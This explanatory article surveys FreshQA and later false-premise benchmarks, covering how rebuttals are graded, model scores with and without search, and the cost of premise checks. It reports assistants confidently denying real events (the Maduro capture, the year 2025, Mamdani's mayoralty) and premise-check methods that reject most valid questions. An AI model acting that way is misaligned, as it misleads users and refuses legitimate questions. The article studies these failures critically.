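# False-premise questions in FreshQA and later benchmarks of current knowledge and hallucination

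## What does FreshQA ask, and when does an answer to a false-premise question count as correct?

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, "When did the UK adopt the Euro?" assumes that the UK adopted the Euro, which it never did, so any date is a wrong answer. A good answer must be a rebuttal, meaning that it states that the premise is false. A valid-premise question is one whose assumptions are true. A question that only asks whether something false is true does not have a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" is an ordinary question with the answer no, as Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is a false-premise question because it assumes that the sun has eyes.

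These questions are difficult for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the text it learned from contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in September 2021 has no data on Argentina's World Cup win in December 2022, so it can be wrong about Lionel Messi's record. But a model can also have the relevant fact and still accept a false premise, for example by giving a year in which the UK joined the euro. Such a plausible but false statement is called a hallucination. Newer information would fix the mistake about Messi but not the one about the euro, which requires the model to check the premise against what it already has. A wrong answer alone does not show which kind of mistake the model made.

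*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) presents FreshQA, a 600-question test of current knowledge. A quarter of the questions have a false premise, and an answer to one of these counts as correct only if it rebuts the premise.

Several collections of false-premise questions preceded FreshQA. For *CREPE* (2022), Yu, Min and colleagues took more than 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had annotators compare each question with its most upvoted reply. In 25% of cases, the reply exposed a false presupposition, meaning a false assumption behind the question. The models they tried did moderately well on explicit errors but struggled with implicit ones, such as a mistaken cause. (QA)², by Najoung Kim and colleagues, consists of 602 questions based on frequent search-engine queries, half of them with questionable premises. *PreWoMe* (2023), which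 uses this dataset, reports a split of 32 questions for adapting a model and 570 for evaluating it. For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues had twenty annotators write 2,365 false-premise questions, each with a minimally edited twin whose premise is true. In their pilot, five models answered "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" as though tigers laid eggs, but four of the five answered correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. They also found that 256 training examples were enough for models with over a billion parameters to tell false premises from true ones more than 70% of the time. FalseQA's questions rest on general knowledge that does not go out of date, while FreshQA adds premises that do.

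### The questions

Vu and colleagues sort FreshQA's questions into four types. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes (one example asks which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping). The answer to a slow-changing question typically changes over several years, and the answer to a fast-changing question typically changes within a year or less. The fourth type is the false-premise question, such as one asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, when he did not play because of his vaccination status. Some of the example answers changed between versions of the paper. The 2023 version gave the number of Tesla's vehicle models as five and Brad Pitt's latest film as *Babylon*, while the peer-reviewed version, *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2024), gives six and *IF*.

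Natural language processing researchers, including the FreshQA team, wrote the questions along with freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who earned $2 per example. The team asked for two levels of difficulty. A one-hop question contains everything needed to look up the answer ("Who is the CEO of Twitter"). A multi-hop question needs an intermediate step, such as finding out which building is the world's tallest before looking up its height. The writers aimed for questions that a person might type into a search engine. They supplied a supporting web address and the year the answer last changed, and for each false-premise question they briefly explained the flaw. The team then reviewed every question by hand, removed duplicates and anything too easy or too controversial, checked the answers against their sources, and added acceptable variants such as other forms of a name. To keep later updates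 manageable, it also dropped questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

Of the 600 questions, 500 form the test set, with 125 of each type. The authors reserved the other 100 for future development. The percentages they report for false-premise questions in April 2023 fit a total of 124, which suggests that one question had already changed type. Each question is therefore worth about 0.8 of a percentage point in the false-premise score. By the same arithmetic, 93 of the 124 concern knowledge from before 2022, so a model trained in 2021 could in principle have had the facts for most of these questions.

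The false premises are of several kinds. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, a guide to the chip company's software for running the benchmark, lists examples. Some premises could never be true, as in the questions of how much bigger 3 is than 4 and which antibiotics work best against the flu (a virus, so none do). Some are invented facts about people, as in a question about the name of Leonardo DiCaprio's third child. Others are false now but could become true, as in the question of when the first human landed on Mars. The error can also be a single word. One question in Vu and colleagues' grading prompt asks to what number the US National Hurricane Center increased the death toll of Hurricane Katrina in January 2023, but the center had lowered it to 1,392.

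A premise can become true or false over time. Vu and colleagues give the example "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" In 2023 Musk had no spouse, so the right response was a rebuttal. If he marries again, the question becomes a fast-changing one with a numerical answer, and the rebuttal becomes wrong. The maintainers would then move the question to another type, which is why the four groups need not stay equal in size. To determine whether the premise holds, a model needs current information, or at least some indication that the matter may have changed, because the wording of the question doesn't settle it.

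Vu and colleagues therefore keep revising the answers. In 2023 they promised regular updates, and in 2024 weekly ones. Their project page, as reproduced in May 2025 by Ecosyste.ms' *freshllms/freshqa*, offers updates "weekly or upon request". It lists 54 dated versions between February 26, 2024 and May 6, 2025, which is nearly one a week, despite a gap of almost seven weeks in the winter. The latest version found in research is dated April 21, 2026. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used it in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* to test whether models repeat false search results. FreshQA scores from different months come from slightly different tests, and Vu and colleagues ask researchers to use the newest version as soon as they can after its release.

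### Relaxed and Strict

For the 2023 results, Vu and colleagues graded the responses by hand in two modes, making more than 50,000 judgments. In relaxed mode they judged only the main answer, while in strict mode they also required every statement in the response to be accurate and up to date. They treat the difference between a model's two scores as a measure of hallucination.

In both modes, the response must give a confident and definite answer, or one from which the correct answer is obvious. The main answer must be correct on its own, and nothing else in the response may contradict it or distort the reader's understanding of the matter. Names must be complete or commonly recognized, and approximate numbers do not count unless the reference answer includes them. If the premise is false, the response must point that out. Under Relaxed, a response can still get credit if it is clumsily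 written or includes false or outdated details that leave the main answer intact. Under Strict, a response with even one minor invented detail gets no credit.

Under Strict, a response that mentions a knowledge cutoff passes only if the fact has evidently not changed since. One response said that, as of September 2021, Ali Daei was the first footballer to score 100 international goals. It passes because nobody can become the first after him. Another said that, as of September 2021, the United Nations had 193 members. That number was still correct, but the response fails because the reader cannot tell whether it is current.

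The table shows how Vu and colleagues apply all this to false premises.

| Question | Gist of the response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the UK adopt the Euro? | The UK never adopted it and has kept the pound | correct | correct |
| How many times has Jeremy Corbyn served as Prime Minister of the UK? | "Zero." | incorrect | incorrect |
| How much longer will Brittney Griner spend in the Russian prison? | An apology, and "no information to suggest" that she is in one | incorrect | incorrect |
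| When did Lionel Messi win his second FIFA World Cup? | The premise is not valid, as Messi has never won one | incorrect | incorrect |
| How much did Elon Musk buy Activision Blizzard for? | As of September 2021 he had not; no information on later events | not reported | incorrect |

The Corbyn verdict is the harshest. "Zero" is true, and a reader can infer from it that Corbyn never held the office. Under Relaxed, that would be enough for a valid-premise question. When asked which language has the third-most native speakers, one model only listed Mandarin, Spanish and English, and the authors gave it credit because the reader can infer the answer. They don't give credit for such implied answers when the premise is false. There is a case for this strictness, since Kaplan argued in 1978, as Yu and colleagues recount, that the adequate and unambiguous reply to such a question is to negate its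 presupposition. But the rule makes false-premise questions somewhat harder to pass than the rest for a reason unrelated to knowledge: a model that doesn't accept the false premise can still get no credit because it didn't state the correction explicitly.

Russia released the basketball player Griner in 2022, as the reference answer states. The response instead cites a lack of information that she is in prison, which could be true even if she were still there. It is therefore closer to an abstention (declining to give a definite answer) than to a rebuttal.

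The Messi response confidently and correctly rejects the premise, but it explains that Messi has never won a World Cup, when he won his first in 2022. It gets no credit even under Relaxed, because the explanation leaves the reader with a false belief. That explanation would have been true in September 2021, so the model seems to have checked the premise and made the error because of its cutoff. It still gets the same score as the bare "Zero".

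The Activision response comes from a demonstration of the paper's automatic grader in Strict mode. Microsoft, not Musk, bought the company. The grader accepted that the response debunks the premise but refused credit because the remark about the cutoff "could potentially confuse the issue". That seems debatable. The disclaimer is accurate, since a model whose training data end in 2021 cannot establish what Musk bought in 2022, the year he bought Twitter. But the user asked about the present, and a response that leaves open whether the purchase has since happened does not quite rebut the premise. Either way, Strict mode denies credit for an honest caveat just as it does for an invented fact. The gap between Relaxed and Strict is therefore a poor measure of hallucination for any model that often mentions its cutoff.

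### FreshEval

Grading long responses by hand is slow, so Vu and colleagues also built an automatic grader, FreshEval. It is a language model prompted with the scoring rules and graded examples, including the Corbyn and Messi cases. Given a question, its acceptable answers and a response, it writes a short comment and then gives a verdict. The researchers found that separate prompts for Relaxed and Strict grading worked better than one prompt for both, and that adding search results to the prompt did not improve agreement with human raters.

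To check FreshEval, two authors independently graded 100 responses, half to valid-premise questions and half to false-premise questions, and compared their verdicts with each other's and with FreshEval's. Agreement between FreshEval and the raters averaged 96.5% under Relaxed and 96% under Strict, but it was uneven.

| Agreement between | Relaxed, valid premise | Relaxed, false premise | Strict, valid premise | Strict, false premise |
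|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two human raters | 98% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| FreshEval and rater 1 | 98% | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| FreshEval and rater 2 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 90% |

Under Strict, all the disagreement falls on false-premise questions. The two human raters differed on four of the 50 responses, and FreshEval differed from one of them on three and from the other on five, so the automatic grader did about as well as a second person. The Strict rules seem to cause the disagreement, since the same two people agreed on all 50 responses under Relaxed. Cutoff disclaimers probably contribute, because the grader has to decide whether a fact has "evidently" stayed the same. The sample is small, and 90% agreement on 50 responses is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. Both raters also helped write the rules, so outsiders might agree less often. A difference of a few points between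 two models' Strict scores on false-premise questions could easily come from the grading.

The FreshLLMs project page still recommends human graders where possible, with FreshEval in either mode as an alternative. It also allows simple measures of word overlap between the response and the reference answer. These work poorly for false-premise questions because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one, as "The UK adopted the Euro in 1999" does with "The UK has never adopted the Euro."

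A recent FreshQA score was probably produced in Relaxed mode. Vu and colleagues used FreshEval in this mode when they re-tested newer models in February 2024, and NVIDIA's evaluator implements the same mode, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default judge. NVIDIA's version still requires a response to point out the false premise explicitly. A response that does so will usually pass even if it adds an invented detail, as long as the detail doesn't undermine the rebuttal.

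## How did chat models do without search, and what did their knowledge cutoff explain?

On April 26, 2023, Vu and colleagues tested a range of language models without internet access on the FreshQA questions. Each model received one question at a time, with no warning about false premises. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but the results are still useful because the authors reported older and newer knowledge separately.

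Google's T5 and PaLM models did worst. With a plain prompt, they rebutted between 0.0% and 1.6% of the false premises, or at most two of 124 questions. Size made no difference, although the models ranged from 770 million to 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Adding a few example trivia questions with answers to the prompt didn't help either. When the example answers also included reasoning, the largest PaLM reached 6.5% under Relaxed evaluation.

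OpenAI's chat models did far better. Under Relaxed, which counts only the main answer, GPT-4 rebutted 66.9% of the false premises (83 questions), ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) 55.6% (69), and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 32.3%. Under Strict, which also requires every statement to be accurate and current, ChatGPT led with 42.7% (53), while GPT-4 fell to 33.9% (42) and GPT-3.5 to 25.8%.

Vu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to outdated answers, which often began "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021", and to refusals. Refusals fail in both modes, so they cannot explain the gap between them, but disclaimers about the cutoff date can. For example, a response that no cryptocurrency had a higher market value than Bitcoin as of September 2021 got no credit under Strict, although this was still true.

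Results on ordinary questions also suggest that ChatGPT led GPT-4 on false premises under Strict because it gave fewer disclaimers, not because it checked premises better. On slow-changing questions, where a disclaimer comes naturally, the two models scored about the same under Relaxed (35.2% for GPT-4 and 32.8% for ChatGPT), but under Strict GPT-4 fell to 4.0% and ChatGPT to 16.0%. Invented details may also explain part of the gap, since the published scores don't separate the two causes.

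### Why OpenAI's models did better

Vu and colleagues infer that OpenAI had probably trained its models to handle false-premise questions. This is a guess from the scores, since they had no access to the training data, but a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, supports it. Codex did at least as well as GPT-3.5 on valid-premise questions under Strict (31.4% against 26.1%), so it did not lack general knowledge, yet it rebutted only 5.6% of the false premises. Training to follow instructions was not enough by itself, because Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with such training, reached only 3.2% under Relaxed.

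Style is another possible explanation. FreshLLMs notes that Codex and Flan-PaLM give short, direct answers. A model that usually answers with a name or a number will rarely produce the explicit correction that FreshQA requires, even if it has the relevant fact. The two explanations are compatible, since training on false-premise questions would also teach a model to write such corrections. The FalseQA experiments suggest that this training may not require many examples.

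### Old and new knowledge

Of the 124 false-premise questions, 93 concerned knowledge from before 2022 and 31 concerned later knowledge. The table shows how many correct answers the published percentages imply under Relaxed evaluation, with valid-premise questions for comparison.

| Model | Valid premise, before 2022 (141 questions) | Valid premise, since 2022 (235) | False premise, before 2022 (93) | False premise, since 2022 (31) |
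|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93 (66%) | 28 (12%) | 7 (8%) | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96 (68%) | 26 (11%) | 40 (43%) | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 108 (77%) | 30 (13%) | 62 (67%) | 7 (23%) |
| GPT-4 | 114 (81%) | 35 (15%) | 78 (84%) | 5 (16%) |

GPT-4 did about as well on false-premise questions as on valid-premise questions about knowledge of the same age. It usually rebutted a false premise if its training data covered the matter, and usually failed otherwise. GPT-3.5 also did much worse on newer knowledge. On older knowledge, it answered 68% of valid-premise questions correctly but rebutted only 43% of false premises, so it often accepted a false premise that its training data could have contradicted. Codex accepted almost all of the older false premises.

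The cutoff explains a much larger share of GPT-4's failures than of the other models'. GPT-4 failed to rebut 41 false premises, 26 of which concerned knowledge since 2022. The figure was 24 of 55 for ChatGPT, 31 of 84 for GPT-3.5, and 31 of 117 for Codex. These counts are upper limits on how many failures newer training data could have fixed, because a model can have the relevant fact and still accept the premise.

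The 31 newer questions are enough to establish the drop but not much more. If they were a random sample, GPT-4's five rebuttals would be compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 33%, and its 78 of 93 on older knowledge with about 75% to 90%, so the ranges don't overlap. But the difference between ChatGPT's seven rebuttals and GPT-4's five could easily be chance. No one matched the newer questions with older ones of equal difficulty, so some of the drop may come from the questions themselves. For example, one asks for the text of Donald Trump's first tweet in 2022, after Elon Musk lifted his ban from Twitter. Musk did lift the ban, but Trump did not tweet that year, so a good answer has to accept one recent claim and reject another.

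### How a model can be right about events after its cutoff

ChatGPT and GPT-4 still rebutted a few newer premises, for several possible reasons. One is that their training data included some material from after September 2021. When Vu and colleagues asked ChatGPT on April 9, 2023 about the recent Russian invasion of Ukraine, it described the war. In reply to a second question, it gave the correct date, February 24, 2022, which neither question had contained. They report that GPT-4 was also trained on data from after its stated cutoff.

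Such leaks are one reason to treat a stated cutoff as approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that companies publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, without guaranteeing that the model has seen nothing later. The real cutoff can be up to a few months after the stated one, but a model's reliable knowledge can also end earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates where it ends from a model's answers about dated events. It found that reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although the company gave July 2024 as the cutoff. The model itself gave September 2021, so asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to decide which premises it could have checked.

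General knowledge can also be enough to refute a claim about a new event. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers showed a language model 800 false claims about eight events it had no reliable knowledge of, and asked on what basis it judged each one. Of the 240 false claims they kept, the model could refute 122 from general knowledge, such as a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. It reported no reliable basis for judging 108 others. These proportions depend on which claims the researchers kept, and the model's account of its reasons may be wrong. Still, a question that presupposes something absurd about 2022 is clearly easier for a model with a 2021 cutoff than a question that presupposes an ordinary event.

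Finally, a model with outdated knowledge can still answer correctly by luck. Vu and colleagues mention the question of which series most recently won the Emmy for best drama. *Succession* had just won, but it had also won in 2020, so an outdated answer happened to be correct. Plausible guesses can also score well on multiple-choice tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots without search on five-option questions about that day's news. The chatbots scored 51–61%, while random guessing would give 20%.

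### "It never happened" and "it happened after my training"

Without search, a model often cannot distinguish a false premise from one that became true after its cutoff. A model with data up to September 2021 has no record of Elon Musk buying Activision Blizzard, which he never did, or Twitter, which he did in 2022. If someone asks what he paid for each, the model may assign a higher probability to one purchase than the other, but it cannot determine whether either happened.

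A model could reject both premises, and it would be right about Activision Blizzard and wrong about Twitter. This would be a rather good strategy on FreshQA. If GPT-4 had rejected every premise it didn't recognize, it could have gained up to 26 of the newer false-premise questions, raising its false-premise score by 21 percentage points. It would have lost some valid-premise questions about recent events, but it had answered only 35 of those 235 correctly. At worst, its overall score would have fallen by nine questions in 500. The score would not reflect most of the harm, because FreshQA gives zero both to "I don't know" and to a confident denial of a real event, although the denial is much worse for a user.

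GPT-4 abstained more often than ChatGPT, refusing to answer 60% of fast-changing questions against 16%. This seems to have lowered its score little, since it still got slightly more of these questions right under Relaxed (14.4% against 10.4%). On a false-premise question, however, an abstention gets no credit. One response to the question about the increased death toll of Hurricane Katrina was that the model could not give the updated figure because its knowledge ended in September 2021. That is honest, but it leaves the false claim of an increase uncorrected. A low score on newer false premises can therefore reflect abstentions as well as invented answers, and the published scores don't show how many there were of each.

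Later models also differ in how they handle questions about events after their cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of notable world events by year, found that accuracy dropped for 2023–2025 and that most models refused more often. One of them, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often for events before its reported cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B tended to keep answering. *LLMLagBench* found that its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to 32.2% after the measured cutoff, a much smaller increase than for Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.

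### Assistants that deny real events

Wrongly rejecting true premises has since become a practical problem. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT replied that it "didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting". FreshQA rewards this kind of answer to false-premise questions, but here the premise was true. Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake, according to the AI critic Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

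WIRED called the errors expected behavior for systems with a knowledge cutoff. CJR disagreed, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later after searching the web. It concluded that ChatGPT had failed to decide correctly when to search, and called this a product defect. That seems right about the product, although there was also more coverage to find after two days. But the missing search explains only why ChatGPT lacked the news, not why it denied the event when it could have said it had no information.

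A model can even reject the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection when the researcher Andrej Karpathy told it that the year was 2025. It accused him of trickery until he gave it internet access. Search doesn't always fix this. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes how Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning in February 2026 treated real search results as satire or as part of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, and one user's examples don't show how common the problem is. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found in 2026 that Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, but did not establish why.

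Despite these cases, models can be selective about which premises they reject. *RPCBench* (2026) compares recommendation requests that contain a flawed premise with versions that don't. Eleven models wrongly criticized only 24 of 4,400 valid requests (0.55%), while they caught about half of the flawed ones. However, the requests came with shared context and did not test knowledge of recent events.

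Results are very different when a model has to judge a premise from memory. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave models true and false presuppositions built from Wikidata, a public database. Without any documents to consult, the small model Olmo 3 7B correctly rejected 96.3% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 15.0% of the true ones. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92.3% of the false ones and accepted 74.0% of the true ones. The researchers conclude that models often reject what they cannot verify. The facts tested were not specifically recent, but a model without search also cannot verify events after its cutoff.

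One possible remedy is to teach models to use dates. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples about invented future events for a model with a stated cutoff of December 2035. If an event falls between 2030 and 2035, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of it. If it falls in 2036 or later, the preferred answer is that it comes after the cutoff, so the model cannot answer. A blanket denial would confuse these two cases. However, the method only works if the model can infer a date or the question gives one, and the questions about Musk's purchases don't give one.

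## What changes when the model gets search results or is told to check the premise?

Vu and colleagues tested the models without search on April 26, 2023. The same day, they also tried giving the model search results and telling it to check the premise. Their search method, FreshPrompt, requires no training and puts dated search results and a few worked examples into the model's prompt.

### How FreshPrompt works

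FreshPrompt sends the question to Google word for word. It then collects the answer box (the direct answer Google sometimes shows at the top), the organic results (the ordinary links), and any entry from Google's database of facts. It also collects related questions that other people searched for and answers from crowdsourced question-and-answer sites. For GPT-4, it takes up to ten organic results, three related questions and three crowdsourced answers.

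FreshPrompt then puts each item in the same format: source, date, title, text snippet and the words Google highlighted. It sorts the items from oldest to newest and keeps the ten newest for GPT-4, or the five newest for GPT-3.5. The newest evidence comes just before the question, which is meant to make the model focus on it. This cutoff can drop an older item that refutes the premise.

Five worked examples come before all this, each with a question, its search results, and brief reasoning that leads to an answer. In one, the question is when Amazon became the first public company worth more than $3 trillion. The results are a CNBC article about Apple reaching $3 trillion in January 2022, a Bloomberg article about Amazon's fall from $1.88 trillion to $879 billion, and a Barron's article that puts Amazon's peak at roughly $1.9 trillion in July 2021. None of the articles states that the premise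 is false. The worked answer concludes, based on the peak, that Amazon never exceeded $3 trillion, and adds that Apple was the first to do so.

Besides supplying search results, FreshPrompt includes a few worked examples with false premises, which show the model that a rebuttal is an acceptable answer. Vu and colleagues didn't test the method without those examples, so some of the improvement may come from them rather than from search.

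### What search changed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Perplexity, the AI search service, then combined GPT-3.5 with Microsoft's Bing.

| Set-up | False premise, Strict | False premise, Relaxed | Valid premise, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's top answer | 11.3 | 12.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3.5 without search | 25.8 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask | 12.9 | 12.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 36.3 | 41.1 | 62.5 |
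| Perplexity | 37.1 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 without search | 33.9 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4 with Self-Ask | 50.0 | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 71.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 |

Search alone can make false-premise questions harder. For the Google baseline, Vu and colleagues used the text of the answer box or, if there was none, the snippet of the first result. This text answered almost half of the valid-premise questions but rebutted only 14 of the 124 false premises. A search engine returns text that matches the question, and such text rarely corrects a false premise.

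Self-Ask, an earlier method, uses worked examples to teach a model to split a question into simpler ones, which Google then answers. It almost doubled GPT-3.5's score on questions with valid premises but halved its score on those with false ones. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The simpler questions may inherit the false premise. Another possibility is that the researchers graded only Self-Ask's final answer, which may have been too short to include a correction. GPT-4 also rebutted fewer false premises with Self-Ask than without search under Relaxed grading, but it rebutted more under Strict.

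A recent experiment with much smaller models had similar results. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, trained models of 0.4 to 3.3 billion parameters to write search queries and use the results from the beginning of their training. On FreshQA's April 2026 version, the 3.3-billion-parameter model with search scored 36.7% on questions with valid premises, against 16.2% for a conventionally trained model without search. On false premises, it scored 3.2%, against 4.0% for the conventional model. None of the models exceeded 6.5% on false premises, even after further training on conversations and search examples, so learning to search apparently did not teach them to question a premise.

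FreshPrompt improved GPT-4's results much more under Strict scoring than under Relaxed. Correct rebuttals rose from 42 to 88 under Strict and from 83 to 93 under Relaxed. Most of the Strict improvement therefore came from answers that already rebutted the premise but contained a disclaimer or an error. The worked answer about Amazon begins with "As of today" and the date, and a model that copies this style no longer mentions its cutoff.

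A test with a single search result in the prompt supports this explanation. GPT-4 rebutted 83 false premises under Relaxed, the same number as without search, but 78 of its answers passed under Strict, up from 42 without search.

The Relaxed results also show that search supplied knowledge GPT-4 lacked about recent events, but did not help with older premises it had accepted despite its training data. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 with FreshPrompt rebutted 18 of the 31 premises about knowledge since 2022, up from 5 without it. On the 93 older premises, the number rebutted fell from 78 to 75, which could be chance.

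The number of results mattered more than anything else Vu and colleagues varied. Under Strict, GPT-4 rebutted 78 false premises with one result, 82 with five, 88 with ten and 93 with fifteen. The order of the results had a smaller effect. In a version that used only the snippets, GPT-4 rebutted 90 premises when the newest result came last, 86 in Google's order (with the top result last) and 85 in random order. Differences this small could come from chance or grading. Removing the answer box slightly lowered overall accuracy but did not lower accuracy on false premises.

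Many models now have built-in search. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) found that all five models it tested had their highest FreshQA accuracy with built-in search, ahead of the external search services it compared.

### What the premise check costs

For the premise check, Vu and colleagues added one sentence after the question: "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering". They report its effect only in combination with FreshPrompt. Under Strict evaluation, it raised the false-premise score from 36.3% to 59.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 71.0% to 77.4% for GPT-4. But it lowered the score on questions with valid premises, sharply for GPT-3.5 (from 62.5% to 27.1%) and slightly for GPT-4 (from 77.1% to 74.2%).

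The premise check raises overall accuracy only if enough questions have false premises. If it raises accuracy by *g* on false-premise questions and lowers it by *l* on valid-premise questions, the share of questions with false premises must be greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). The paper doesn't give this break-even point, but readers can calculate it from the paper's percentages.

| Model and scoring mode | False-premise questions gained (of 124) | Valid-premise questions lost (of 376) | Break-even share of false premises |
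|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Strict | 29 | 133 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, Relaxed | 28 | 133 | 61% |
| GPT-4, Strict | 8 | 11 | 31% |
| GPT-4, Relaxed | 14 | 9 | 17% |

The check would improve GPT-3.5's overall accuracy only if most questions had false premises. In CREPE, 25% of the Reddit questions did. At that rate, GPT-4's accuracy would fall slightly under Strict and rise slightly under Relaxed. GPT-4's break-even points are rough because they depend on a net change of about ten questions in each group. They also give every error equal weight, whereas a medical service, for example, might accept several needless corrections to avoid endorsing one dangerous assumption.

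Telling GPT-3.5 to check the premise hurt its accuracy even on questions whose answers never change. With search results provided, its Strict score on these questions fell from 80.2% to 38.9%. Vu and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, but the instruction probably led GPT-3.5 to reject true premises.

The check also seems to correct a different kind of mistake than search does. Under Relaxed, GPT-4 rebutted 78 of 93 older premises without search, 75 with FreshPrompt, and 84 with FreshPrompt and the check. On newer premises, adding the check to FreshPrompt raised its rebuttals from 18 to 23 of 31. At least some of the mistakes it made with search alone were therefore not due to missing information, because GPT-4 could avoid them with the same search method when told to look for a false premise.

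### Does a better model remove the trade-off?

GPT-4's losses were small, which suggested that they might disappear as models improved. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the losses often remained. They compared direct answering with several ways of detecting false premises, using models from five families and four sets of questions. (QA)² and CREPE contain questions that people really asked. Syn-QA² contains matched questions with true and false premises, built from Wikidata. For Cancer-Myth, a language model wrote questions from fictional patients, and physicians verified them.

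Some methods first ask the model whether the question contains a false assumption, then have it answer accordingly. Others list the question's assumptions, check each one, and tell the model what to correct. The researchers also tried automatically rewriting the prompt to improve results. They gave the models no documents, four relevant passages, or all available passages, and also let Gemini 3 Flash search the web.

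Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a false premise, 5 means a clear rebuttal with a correct explanation. For a valid premise, 5 means the response answers without questioning the premise, even if the answer is wrong, so this score measures unnecessary objections rather than accuracy. In a check against three graduate students on the three non-medical sets, Gemini agreed with the other raters at least as well as each student did.

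Wang and colleagues estimated how common false premises are by labeling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 13 had false premises. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 7% to 21%, and two annotators agreed on only 85% of the labels. Still, the estimate is well below the shares in CREPE (25%) and FreshQA (about a quarter). They used 13% to combine the scores for questions with and without false premises.

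The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without documents. The last column applies the researchers' formula to their published percentages.

| Method | False premises fully rebutted | Valid premises rejected or seriously questioned | Combined score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 0% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 3% | 4.65 |
| List and check presuppositions | 57% | 32% | 3.80 |
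| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 75% | 2.86 |
| First ask whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 95% | 1.66 |

The last method resembles Vu and colleagues' premise check. Its excellent rebuttal score would put it near the top of a benchmark made up only of false-premise questions, but it also objects to nearly every valid question. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, methods that did better on false-premise questions tended to do worse on valid questions, and direct answering had the best combined score.

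Tuning the prompt on both kinds of question can make the trade-off much milder, but it doesn't do so reliably. On Cancer-Myth, the prompt tuned this way rebutted many more false premises with almost no loss on the other questions, and it would beat direct answering whenever more than about 12% of questions had false premises. On CREPE, however, its combined score was about 4.6, compared with 4.85 for direct answering.

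Training on unbalanced data can be worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth and valid questions from a general science test. The model then rejected every valid cancer question. From this training data, it could learn to treat cancer questions as having false premises without checking them.

### Why the checks reject true premises

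To find where the models failed, Wang and colleagues gave them correctly extracted presuppositions and asked only whether each was true or false. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 93 of 100 false presuppositions as false but only 38 of 116 true ones as true. The problem was therefore in judging the presuppositions, not finding them. As in the team's Wikidata test, the models often rejected what they couldn't verify.

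More evidence did not consistently help. On the Wikidata questions, Llama 3 8B accepted 23% of true presuppositions without documents, 44% with four passages and only 13% with all passages. The researchers suspect that the extra passages were less relevant. Web search made little difference to Gemini's fact-checking. The share of true presuppositions it accepted rose from 74% to 76% on the Wikidata questions and fell from 33% to 31% on the cancer questions. Some of the cancer presuppositions are hard to confirm from general sources, such as one based on what a patient's oncologist recommended.

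When Gemini answered without a separate check, web search was more useful. On Syn-QA², it raised the share of full rebuttals from 76% to 89%, while outright rejections of valid questions stayed at 8%. On Cancer-Myth and CREPE, it did not change the rebuttal rate. This suggests that search can help a model rebut false premises without making it reject more valid questions, at least when the premise is a simple fact it can look up.

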